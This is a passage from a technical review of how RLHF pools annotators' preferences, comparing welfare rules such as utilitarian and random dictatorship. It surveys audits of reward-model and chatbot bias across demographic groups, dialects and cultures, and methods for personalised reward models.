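and a person's welfare is the sum of each weight times the corresponding impact. Suppose that a model delivers 0.3 more detail and 0.1 less warmth than a coin toss. A person with weights of 2 for detail and 1 for warmth gains 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Someone who dislikes detail (−1) and values warmth (2) gets −0.5, and would have been better off with the coin toss. The list of impacts contains everything needed to work out each person's welfare, however complicated the model is.

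Wojtowicz and colleagues compare four rules:

- The utilitarian rule averages everyone's weights and always chooses the option with the higher average utility.
- Random dictatorship draws a person at random for each question and chooses what that person would prefer.
- Harm-bounded rules maximise average welfare but don't let anyone's welfare fall below a chosen floor.
- Pooled RLHF fits one set of weights to everyone's comparisons.

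### What pooled RLHF amounts to

The researchers prove that pooled RLHF has the same impact as drawing, for each question, one of the annotators who labelled it and copying that person's choice. The proof uses the same property of the logistic loss as the Borda result. When the loss is at its minimum, the errors in the predicted choice rates, each multiplied by the difference in features, sum to zero. The impact depends on the choice rates only through a sum weighted in the same way, so replacing the predicted rates with the observed ones doesn't change it. The result requires the training questions to have the same mix as the questions users ask.

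If annotators also choose without error and each supplies the same share of labels on every question, pooled RLHF is equivalent to random dictatorship. Nobody can then gain by misreporting, since a false label only makes the model more likely to give an answer that the person dislikes. In the earlier example, 60 people could help A win by lying about B and C because policy training pushed the model towards the option with the highest reward. Here the model instead picks each option with the probability that the reward model predicts. The study therefore leaves out the amplification that a small KL coefficient produces, and may understate what minorities lose in practice.

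Ordinary RLHF can learn the utilitarian weights if developers know who supplied each label and adjust how much each annotator counts on each question. If every annotator counts equally on every question, at most one set of weights can reproduce the pooled choice rates, and it may not be the utilitarian one. Pooling can therefore cause the failure even when the data are sufficient to learn the utilitarian weights.

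### Results from four sets of real choices

The team applied the rules to choices about which patient should receive a kidney, which organisation should receive donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare (the Moral Machine experiment) and which chatbot answer is best. The chatbot data come from 2,387 of the annotators in Community Alignment, each with at least 20 comparisons. A language model turned the answers into numerical features, which the team reduced to 15.

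The table shows how often the fitted weights predicted a person's held-out choices, how evenly people split on an average question, and how much lower average welfare is under random dictatorship than under the utilitarian rule.

| Choices | Predicted correctly | Average split | Loss under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 83–17 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 74.5% | 80–20 | 26.0% |
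| Food distribution | 79.5% | 76–24 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 60.1% | 70–30 | 41.8% |

The losses look larger than losses in total satisfaction because they are shares of the gain over a coin toss. In the earlier example with an 80–20 split and equally strong preferences, always giving the majority's answer satisfies 80% of users, matching the population's split satisfies 68%, and a coin toss satisfies 50%. Matching therefore loses 12 of the 30 points that the majority's answer gains over a coin toss, or 40%. The measured loss for chatbot answers is smaller, partly because people nearly agree on some questions, and on those the two rules rarely give different answers.

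The 26% would also apply to pooled RLHF if people chose without error and every annotator had the same influence on every question. Community Alignment doesn't meet the second condition because annotators wrote many of their own prompts. But random dictatorship still gives a rough estimate of the average loss from following annotators in proportion to their numbers.

In theory, the loss has no upper limit. If everyone chose consistently, random dictatorship would have the college adviser give general advice 80% of the time, for an average utility of 0.104, compared with 0.14 for a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that cases like this, where a small group cares far more than a large one, don't arise in their four datasets. In the kidney and food choices, people differ mainly over how much each feature matters. With chatbot answers and the Moral Machine, they also disagree about whether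 a feature is good or bad.

On chatbot answers, pooled RLHF, random dictatorship and the utilitarian rule all left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have, so a better average doesn't protect everyone. When people chose consistently, random dictatorship gave the most even results of the rules compared in all four datasets, and pooled RLHF was a distant second. Following annotators in proportion to their numbers seems to lower average welfare but spread it more evenly.

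Harm-bounded rules set a floor on each person's welfare and prevent the worst losses by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. A floor of zero guarantees that nobody does worse than with a coin toss, and raising the floor as far as possible for everyone gives the max-min objective. On chatbot answers, these rules kept every annotator above the floor, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. A few annotators accounted for most of this drop. If someone disagrees with everyone else on every question, keeping that person at zero removes nearly all of the model's advantage over a coin toss.

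### How reliable the welfare figures are

The annotators with the most unusual preferences may have distinctive tastes, or the researchers may have estimated their preferences badly, since 20 comparisons are not many for estimating 15 weights. To check this, the team split each person's data in half and used each half to calculate how including one person changes another's welfare. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.39 for chatbot answers, compared with 0.90 for kidney allocation. Much of the protection from a harm-bounded rule could therefore be against losses that are estimation errors.

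The Moral Machine results are the least reliable. The fitted weights predicted only 60% of held-out choices, and their average log loss was 1.005 (lower is better). Assigning every choice a probability of 50% would have given 0.693, so the estimated strengths of preference were less accurate than assuming no preference. The kidney data are much more reliable. Respondents changed their answers to repeated questions only 6.9% of the time, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of their disagreement with each other.

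Linear utility seems to be a reasonable approximation. Adding a squared term for each feature improved both measures of prediction only for the kidney data. If people's true utilities included such terms, using the linear ones would reduce welfare by 0.9% to 4.0%. These figures don't show whether the 15 features describe everything people care about in a chatbot's answer, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that 15 are enough.

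Comparing the strength of different people's preferences is also a problem. The Bradley-Terry fit gives larger weights to people who choose more consistently, and the utilitarian rule then treats those larger weights as stronger preferences. A careful annotator who mildly prefers short answers could therefore outweigh a distracted one who badly needs long answers.

### Other tests that change whose feedback counts

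*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes pairs of models trained with DPO, one on mostly Democratic feedback and the other on mostly Republican feedback. Both models in a pair start from the same base and learn from the same questions and candidate answers. But the users are simulated, with one set of preferences for each party constructed from survey results, so the simulated Republicans don't disagree with one another as real ones do. The study also has no pairs of models trained on the same political mix, so the researchers treat the political direction in which the models moved as stronger evidence than the distance between them. The same caution applies to Ali and colleagues' comparisons.

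Another way to test for group differences is to leave some groups out of the training data. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that predicts how people of different backgrounds judge offensive text. The researchers excluded five groups from training, including Brazilians and people aged 50 or over. The model's predicted probabilities were more accurate for the groups in the training data than for the excluded ones. This suggests that a group's judgements contain information missing from other groups' data, although the experiment tested predictions of ratings, not a chatbot's answers.

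Several recent projects adapt models to one country at a time, but they differ on which data are suitable. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) fine-tunes reward models on PRISM participants from seven countries. *PLURAL* (2026) describes PRISM as too Western and lacking in value diversity, and uses Indian and Brazilian annotators from Community Alignment as a baseline for its own dataset. In contrast, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) keeps one model for everyone and selects or reweights feedback so that the annotators match the population. It tests whether the model moves towards criteria that a representative panel chose. These criteria give the public more say in what counts as success than a GPT-4o-mini score does.

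### What these designs can show about cause

When researchers change only the source of the labels, and the resulting models differ by more than chance would produce, the labels caused the difference. This doesn't show that gender, race or politics caused it, because researchers can't assign these traits at random and the groups may differ in other ways. Ali and colleagues balanced the number of ratings in each comparison, but that doesn't remove the other differences between groups. For example, if most of their Black participants lived in the United States, comparing them with White participants would partly compare Americans with Germans.

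Differences in how carefully or consistently groups give feedback could also look like differences in values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If one group includes more such annotators than another, models trained on the two groups' feedback may behave differently even if the groups want the same things.

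The participants chose to take part, through Prolific or the data-labelling company that Community Alignment used, so they may not resemble the people who use chatbots. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few conservatives, older adults and gender minorities. They also removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing quality checks, which probably reduced noise but could have changed the groups' make-up if some kinds of people failed more often.

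The models were small and mostly lacked the safety training of commercial chatbots, so the same feedback might have changed a commercial model less. The outcomes were also narrow, since a toxicity score on gender-related prompts doesn't measure whether women or men find a chatbot more useful overall.

A more direct way to test the alignment gap would be to train three models on equal numbers of labels, one on each group's feedback and one on the pooled feedback. New members of both groups would then compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If each group preferred its own model to the pooled one by a wider margin than it preferred one of two models trained on feedback from different samples of that group, the researchers would have measured how much worse pooling makes the answers in the judgement of the group's own members.

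## Audits of released reward models and chat models

Outside researchers can rarely retrain a commercial model on different people's feedback, but they can test models that developers have released. These audits measure three different things.

- **Opinion match:** whether a model's scores or answers resemble what a group says in surveys.
- **Scoring bias:** whether a model scores text by or about one group differently from comparable text by or about another.
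- **Group accuracy:** how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response that members of a group chose themselves.

Only group accuracy directly measures whether a reward model fails a group. A reward model's scores can match a group's opinions on gun control and still mispredict which of two travel plans the group's members would prefer. Most audits measure something else, and group accuracy is the hardest to measure because it requires new choices from members of every group.

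### Whose opinions reward models match

Yang used seven open reward models, including UltraRM and Starling, to score the possible answers to survey questions. The main source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew's American surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. A softmax turned each model's rewards into a distribution over the answers:

P(answer c) = e^(r(q, c)) / Σ e^(r(q, c′)), where the sum runs over all answers to question q.

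A model's alignment with a group on one question is 1 minus the distance between their answer distributions, with the distance scaled so that its largest possible value is 1. Overall alignment is the average over questions. If the answers have a natural order, the distance reflects it, so "agree" is closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree".

Alignment with people depended mainly on which model was tested. On questions built from PRISM, models' alignment with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between rankings on OpinionQA. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also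 ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

A reward model that scores every answer equally could produce some of this pattern. With four ordered answers, the formula would assign each a probability of 25%. The model's alignment would then be 0.83 with a group that splits 40–30–20–10 over the answers, but only 0.64 with a group that splits 70–20–8–2. Groups with strong shared views would rank low for every such model, and the models' rankings would agree. Comparing each reward model with this uniform baseline would show how much of the result comes from what the models learned.

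Yang also tried to shift the scores by adding demographic information to the prompt, as a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer about the trait. The shifts were tiny (effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15), and the models usually matched the target group better without the added information. Yang collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

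### Comparing scores across prompts

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a group-fairness benchmark, reports that all eight reward models it tested treat groups unequally. The groups are eight academic fields, such as physics and economics. The team collected 2,000 papers per field from the paper repository arXiv. Each model scored each paper's real abstract as a response to a request to write an abstract for its title. The team reasoned that, because experts wrote all the abstracts, a fair model should give every field the same average score. For every model, the averages differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

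With 2,000 abstracts per field, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation is enough to be statistically significant, so the number of significant pairs is a poor measure of how large the differences are. The test statistics imply that field accounts for between 3% and 18% of the variance in scores, depending on the model.

A more basic problem is that the fields have different prompts. Adding the same constant to every reward on a prompt doesn't affect training, so a reward model that scores physics far above economics could train the same chatbot as one that scores them equally. The benchmark also contains no choices by physicists or economists, so it can't show whether either group gets answers it dislikes.

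Song and colleagues also conclude that better reward models are fairer, because the two highest-ranked models had the smallest gaps between fields relative to their average score. But this ratio depends on the zero point of a model's scores, which is arbitrary. One model has a gap of −112% because its average score is negative. Nemotron-4-340B, the top-ranked model, has a gap of 12% by this measure, yet differences between fields account for about 16% of the variance in its scores, the second-highest share among the eight models.

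### When a difference in scores changes the answers

Suppose a man and a woman ask for the same career advice, and a reward model gives a direct reply 3 points and a warm reply 2 points when the prompt mentions a man. If both replies lose a point when the prompt mentions a woman, the gap between them stays the same and training is unaffected. If the direct reply falls to 1 point and the warm reply stays at 2, the chatbot learns to give men direct advice and women warm advice.

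*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of the second pattern. The team, mostly at Meta, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. A Skywork reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. The difference was larger for responses the language model had written for those prompts, so it wasn't just a constant added to every score. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic versions of a prompt.

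Demir and colleagues' remedy first swaps the demographic words in a response, such as "she" for "he". The reward model can then score the answers to both versions under the same prompt, which removes any difference in scale. Training penalises the remaining gap between the average scores. They report that this reduces the differences while preserving quality. They apply the remedy only where race or gender shouldn't affect the answer. In those cases the two users need the same thing, so the bias can arise even if all annotators agree. The bias is a real fault in the reward model, but it doesn't show that pooling conflicting preferences was the cause.

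Image generators have a similar problem. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, adjusted images to score higher with several popular reward models, using prompts that didn't mention race. With two of the models, a classifier labelled more than 80% of images of Black people as white after the adjustment.

### African American English

Dialect is a better test of whether a reward model serves a group, because people write their prompts in it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. The study translated the prompts and responses into African American Language (AAL), the paper's term for African American English, using grammar and spelling rules that AAL speakers had checked.

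Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74% on the translated text. All 17 models did worse, 12 of them significantly. In one example, where the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN, a model ranked a refusal above a response revealing the PIN in the original version, but below it in the translation.

Mire and colleagues kept the preference labels from the original text, assuming that translation doesn't change which response is better, and didn't ask AAL speakers which responses they preferred. The test therefore measures whether a reward model ranks responses the same way in another dialect. This consistency matters for users, but a model could pass without reflecting preferences that AAL speakers don't share with the original annotators. Some of the drop may also come from awkward translations. In the developers' own test of the spelling rules on social media posts, AAL-speaking students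 rated the results only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

All 17 reward models scored responses machine-translated into African American Language (AAL) lower than the originals. But on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly from Twitter, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher and nine scored the AAL version significantly higher. The human-written texts had no prompts and looked little like chatbot answers, so neither result settles whether reward models score AAL lower in general.

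The reward models also preferred replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in AAL. AAL speakers may not dislike this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English.

Mire and colleagues suggest that the lower accuracy comes partly from a shortage of AAL in preference data. If so, adding more could help AAL speakers without making the model worse for anyone else, which would make this problem easier to fix than a conflict between groups' preferences.

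### Predicting different groups' choices

*Whose Preferences?* (2024) comes closer to measuring group accuracy, though it studied judgements of fairness rather than choices between chatbot answers. Models trained on these judgements predicted the answers of some demographic groups better than others. No single factor the researchers examined fully explained the gaps. Groups whose members disagree more among themselves may be harder to predict, but disagreement was similar across groups, except when the researchers compared people under and over 38.

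*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a cultural benchmark covering ten languages and their associated cultures. One leading model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had an accuracy of 78.1% in German and 67.6% in Arabic. It did better in Thai (73.6%) than in Spanish (69.2%), so the pattern isn't simply a Western advantage. The benchmark's correct answers are culturally appropriate responses, which may differ from what most people in a culture would choose. The model may also be worse at processing some languages.

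PRISM would allow a more direct test, since it records who made each choice. Raj trained a pooled reward model on choices from 1,113 of its participants, and the model correctly predicted 64% of the 5,402 choices made by 278 others. A model with roughly a fourteenth as many parameters did only about 3 points worse, so model size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

Breaking that figure down by group would show which groups the pooled model serves badly, but only if the groups are fairly large. A group with a tenth of the test participants would have about 28 people and 540 choices, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. Two groups of that size would have to differ by nearly 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant, or more if choices by the same person tend to be alike.

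Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a reward model is. If 55% of a group prefers A to B, a reward model that scores A higher by 0.2 matches that split and one that scores it higher by 5 greatly exaggerates it, but both get the same accuracy. In training with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the first gap multiplies the chat model's odds of producing A rather than B by about 7, and the second by e⁵⁰. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found similar reward gaps whether or not annotators agreed, and report that language models used as judges also fail to account for disagreement. An audit should therefore compare predicted probabilities with each group's split, as well as count correct predictions.

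*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models predict individual users' preferences. The two responses in each pair are equally good in general, but one fits a particular user's needs better. Leading reward models struggled to identify the better fit. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly with the quality of responses produced using that model, so these errors seem to affect the chatbot too.

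### Which people chat models agree with

The best-known opinion audits of chat models, by Santurkar and colleagues (2023) and Durmus and colleagues (2024), are now dated. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports their finding that models' answers tended to match Western values and varied less than people's. It also reports that OpenAI's instruction-tuned models gave answers closer to the opinions of demographic groups that resembled their annotators than to those of other groups.

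Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, repeated this kind of test with ten newer commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each model 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, and took its most common answer. The comparison group was 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, a person's alignment with a model is

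1 − (distance between the two answers) / (number of possible answers).

The models gave answers closer to those of people who were richer, more educated or from more Western European countries. Alignment also varied with religion and occupation. A person's country alone explained about as much of the variation in alignment as 15 social traits did together, and country and those traits combined explained substantially more.

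Yang's reward models, by contrast, matched less educated Americans best. The two results don't show that policy training reverses a reward model's leanings, because the models, surveys and scoring methods all differ.

GPT-5.5 had an average alignment of 0.61 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.75. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that Claude understands Europeans better, because on a five-point scale, a model that always chooses the middle answer scores at least 0.6 with everyone, while one that chooses an extreme can score as low as 0.2. The analysis also leaves out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or specific institutions, so the analysis may miss some of the sharpest conflicts between groups.

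Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested values in everyday answers by comparing 21 chat models with the 15,000 people in their five-country survey, using the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. The models' scores covered only 41% of people's scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and security-oriented answers.

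The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch, because each person's score is based on only a few choices and so varies more by chance than a model's score, which averages its answers to all the prompts. But this chance variation can't explain why so many sets of four sampled answers contained no traditional option.

### Where the skew comes from

A chatbot's leanings could come from its pretraining text, the candidate answers, the selection of annotators, the instructions they followed or the way their choices were combined. An audit of a finished model can't separate these causes, because researchers would have to change one while keeping the others the same.

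*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three pairs of open models, before and after post-training, on 59 Pew questions about economics. In one task, the models played individual survey participants, and the researchers added up their answers. In the other, the models directly estimated what share of people would give each answer. The table shows the total variation distance from people's real answers, where lower is better.

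| Model | Playing participants, before | Playing participants, after | Direct estimate, before | Direct estimate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

After post-training, the simulated participants gave answers that were much too similar, although two of the three models became better at estimating the real distribution of answers. The larger models apparently still had information about how opinions vary but didn't reproduce that variation when playing individuals. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups by a factor of about two, while the base models reduced them to about 70% of their real size.

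This loss of variety is what one would expect if policy training amplified majority preferences. But post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning and often other kinds of reinforcement learning, and Grief-Albert and colleagues leave open which stage is responsible. They also had to prompt the two kinds of model differently. And the base models' advantage is partly just variety, since giving every answer equal probability would score 0.271, about as well as they did. (They did clearly beat this baseline on a measure that gives credit for near misses.)

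According to Mire and colleagues, Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after preference training in 2024 and showed that the training affects several global varieties of English unequally. This suggests that post-training is one source of unequal performance, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the choice of annotators and how much from pooling their preferences.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on pretraining. The researchers built reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same comparisons and training settings, then scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based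 models ranked words about relationships higher, such as "love" and "friends". The original language models differed in the same way. Because both reward models learned from the same labels, neither the annotators nor the pooling of their labels can explain the difference.

The gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. Largely closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons. A published pair based on Llama and Gemma still differed after more than 630,000, though the developers had trained them in a way that may preserve more of the base model.

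These tests used mainly one-word answers, and preferring "love" to "freedom" isn't characteristic of any particular demographic group. The results still matter for experiments on group differences, because the datasets with the best information about annotators are often small. Raj's PRISM set has about 27,000 comparisons, and a reward model trained on only one country's participants would have far fewer, so its apparent national preferences may come largely from the base model.

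The starting model can also influence the chatbot in two ways, through the KL penalty and through the reward model. Christian and colleagues point out that removing the KL penalty's bias, as Xiao and colleagues propose, solves only half the problem, because the reward model inherits leanings of its own.

The candidate answers used in training are another cause of failure, separate from pooling. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that all four training methods they tried learned a range of values better from deliberately varied candidates written by one model than from ordinary candidates written by 21 models.

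Most evidence on how annotators and instructions affect models comes from training experiments. Ali and colleagues varied whose ratings they used and found modest differences between the resulting models. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained separate reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness labels and found that instructions can matter a great deal. A chatbot that seems to reflect one group's values may therefore reflect the instructions its annotators were given.

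None of these audits isolates pooling, as a direct comparison of pooled and separate training would.

### What developers disclose about annotators

Outsiders also need to know who labelled the data. Mire and colleagues describe the information about most preference datasets as limited. OpenAI's 2022 description of InstructGPT's contractors was a partial exception, and Meta has since published much more about the people who labelled its Community Alignment dataset. Meta balanced the samples in all five countries by age, gender and ethnicity, and 44% of the annotations include a written reason for the choice. These reasons can help distinguish a difference in values from a misunderstanding or a missed error. However, publishing the dataset doesn't reveal whose preferences shaped Meta's own chatbots.

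Besides recruiting representative annotators, developers can seek public input on a model's written specification. This input can change the standard that annotators or AI judges apply, but it can't correct leanings inherited from pretraining or supply missing candidate answers. To tell whether it changed a model, outsiders would need the specification from before and after the consultation, the instructions annotators received, and a comparison of models trained under each version.

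## Whether separate or personal reward models recover the loss

If pooling loses information about people's preferences, a reward model that takes into account who is choosing should predict their choices better. Developers could fit a separate model to each group or person, or use one model that infers a person's tastes from a few earlier choices. Tests on real people have found modest gains so far.

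### Correcting for how each person rates

Raj leaves his pooled PRISM model, which predicted 64% of new participants' choices, unchanged. He corrects its scores with a slope and an offset for each person:

predicted rating = slope · reward + offset.

A handful of ratings gives a poor estimate of anyone's slope or offset, so he pulls each estimate towards the average for all participants:

personal value = ω · (estimate from the person's own ratings) + (1 − ω) · (average for everyone), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

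τ² measures how much people truly differ, and V measures how uncertain the person's own estimate is. V falls as ratings accumulate, so ω rises towards 1. Statisticians call this weighting empirical-Bayes shrinkage. On PRISM's 100-point scale, Raj estimates that offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points and that single ratings miss the prediction by about 23. If someone's ratings average 10 points above the prediction, the formula gives that person an offset of about 5 points after five ratings and about 8 after twenty.

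With one correction shared by everyone, the typical (root-mean-square) error in a predicted rating was 25.5 points. Fitting each person separately reduced it to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.3. Shrinkage's 8.6% improvement over the shared correction fell to 5.9% when Raj tested it on conversations he had left out of the fitting. Shrinkage did worse than the shared correction with about three ratings per person and began to help at five. Even with all available ratings, it made predictions worse for 28% of people.

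These corrections don't change which of two responses scores higher, so accuracy on pairs stays the same and a chatbot would learn to give much the same answers.

Raj also reports a much larger gain from relabelling PRISM's comparisons with the corrected rewards and training new models on them with DPO. Accuracy on people outside the training data rose by 8.8 points for Llama 3 8B and 12.9 points for Mistral 7B. Personal tastes probably don't explain this gain, because the corrected reward ranks a person's two responses in the same order as the pooled reward. Relabelling therefore replaces the person's choice with the pooled model's ranking. The new models may have improved because the labels were more consistent. Relabelling with the uncorrected reward would test this.

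### Inferring tastes from a few choices

To change which answer ranks first, a model has to learn what each person likes. Many designs treat a person's tastes as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly, and estimate it from past choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) sets up the task in this way:

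1. Split each user's comparisons into a reference set and a target set.
2. Estimate the user's tastes from the reference set.
3. Score the responses in the target set with a reward that depends on this estimate.

A new user then only has to supply a reference set. In the earlier example, the 70% group picks y₁ 88% of the time and the 30% group picks it 12% of the time. Before seeing any choices, the model gives a new user a 30% chance of belonging to the smaller group. If the user picks y₂, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 76%, and a second y₂ raises it to 96%.

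Groups that differ less take far more data to tell apart. If the groups pick y₁ 60% and 40% of the time, the model can be 90% sure that a user belongs to the smaller group only when the user has chosen y₂ eight more times than y₁. A typical member of that group needs about 40 comparisons to reach that lead, but the median PRISM participant supplied 19.

A factorised reward applies Mukherjee and colleagues' idea of shared traits to individuals, giving each user a personal mixture of traits instead of assigning them to a group. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses this design. The design needs several users to judge the same prompts, which PRISM doesn't provide.

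*P-GenRM* (2026) learns typical user profiles (prototypes) from the data, so it can use the preferences of people with similar tastes to predict a new user's. In Raj's test on held-out conversations, it reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.1%, compared with 5.9% for his individual corrections. When each person supplies little data, similar people may be a better guide than the average of everyone.

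Other designs differ mainly in where they store what they learn about the user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) stores it as a written persona that guides the reward model's prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for updating the reward model itself when it is applied to a user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly from a few examples.

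Developers can use a personal reward model without training a separate chatbot for each person. The chatbot can draft several answers, and the reward model can pick the one that suits the user best.

### Adapting without retraining

A transformer can also read a person's earlier comparisons as part of its input and predict the next choice without changing its weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simple version. For each earlier comparison, let d be the difference between the two responses' features, and let z be +1 if the person chose y₁ and −1 otherwise. The model predicts that y₁ will win a new comparison, with feature difference d_q, with probability

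σ( average of z · dᵀ U d_q ),

where U is a matrix that the model learns in training and then keeps fixed.

The team proves that these predictions can stay wrong however many comparisons a person supplies, because the average of z · d levels off as preferences get stronger. Suppose there is one feature, and the two responses always differ by 1 on it. The average is 0.46 for a person who gives the feature a weight of 1, and 0.96 for a person who gives it a weight of 4. If U correctly converts 0.46 into 1, it converts 0.96 into about 2.1 instead of 4. The model then predicts that the second person will choose the response with more of the feature 89% of the time, when the true rate is 98%.

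Sun and colleagues' theorem shows that a single-layer model with a fixed linear decoder can't adapt correctly from binary choices. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that even expressive transformers can't. Under their own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on enough varied comparisons from one person would recover that person's weights, so the choices contain the information that the single-layer model can't extract.

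To correct this, they use response times as a further clue to how strongly people care. They prove that this removes the bias and report large improvements in robustness on synthetic data and on real people's decisions. The method may be harder to use with chatbots, because people spend much of their response time reading.

### Gains on real and simulated users

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for 13 American demographic groups. They rewrote Pew survey questions as messages to a chatbot and used each group's most common answer as the preferred response. Training with DPO raised the share of new questions on which a model favoured its group's most common answer from 39.8% to 47.1%. These figures are averages over the groups and four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

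The table sets this result beside others from earlier sections. The measures differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Whose preferences | Measure | Without group or personal information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | 1,394 PRISM participants | Error in predicted rating, in points | 25.5 | 23.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Pew respondents in 13 groups | Match with the group's most common answer | 39.8% | 47.1% |
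| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Annotators judging helpfulness | Choices predicted correctly | 68.2% | 72.6% |
| Shirali and colleagues | Three simulated types | Agreement with the true average reward | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Simulated minorities, outnumbered 10 to 1 | Wins against the starting model | 45% | 57% |

Some of these gains may have other causes. Zhao and colleagues compare their trained models with the model before any training on Pew questions, so part of the 7-point gain may come from practice with such questions. Their better evidence comes from questions on which two groups' most common answers differ. Models picked their own group's answer 40.6% of the time, while models trained for another group picked it 28.0% of the time. The training therefore taught them something specific to the group, but the study didn't train a model on everyone's answers,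 so it doesn't measure how much pooling reduces performance. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, much of the benefit may have come from balancing the data.

Benchmarks with simulated users also tend to favour personalised methods because of how those users are constructed. In PersonalLLM, one of the benchmarks that *Using Context Is Not Enough* uses, each user is a combination of existing reward models, which gives an advantage to methods that represent people as mixtures of reward functions. The benchmark's designers also decide how strongly its users disagree, so a high score doesn't measure how strongly real people disagree.

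### Why the gains may be small

Small gains from separate or personal reward models could mean that people want much the same things, that each person supplies too little data, or that people's inconsistent choices limit how well any model can predict them.

These are hard to tell apart. Suppose, for example, that 70% of people prefer y₁, 30% prefer y₂, and everyone chooses their preferred response 75% of the time.

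| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Best possible pooled model | 60% |
| Personal model that identifies 80% of people's preferences correctly | 65% |
| Personal model that identifies everyone's preference correctly | 75% |

If people never made mistakes, the pooled model would be right 70% of the time and the perfect personal model 100%. Their mistakes therefore halve the possible gain, from 30 points to 15, and errors in identifying people's preferences cut it to 5. A researcher who saw only the 5-point gain might conclude that people mostly agree, even though three in ten want the other answer.

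Other tests suggest that model size isn't the main limit. In *P-GenRM*'s experiments, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 63.3% of PRISM choices with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% with 70 billion. The larger model did better on Chatbot Arena, predicting 71.1% of choices compared with 67.2% for the smaller one. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version on all three parts of the benchmark.

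The shortage of data is easier to document. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* kept only 131 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users when it selected those with enough conversations, and these users had a median of seven conversations each. It kept 723 PRISM participants, with a median of five. It also removed response pairs that a user had rated nearly equal, which should make the remaining choices less noisy and easier to predict.

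*One Adapts to Any* also uses a set of summary comparisons from only 40 people, with about 3,750 from each. The researchers give their models at most 150 per person, to imitate realistic conditions. Training on more of the set could help show why the gain is small. If accuracy kept rising as a model received 50, 500 and then 3,000 of a person's comparisons, lack of data would be much of the reason. If accuracy levelled off early, noise or shared preferences would be more likely explanations.

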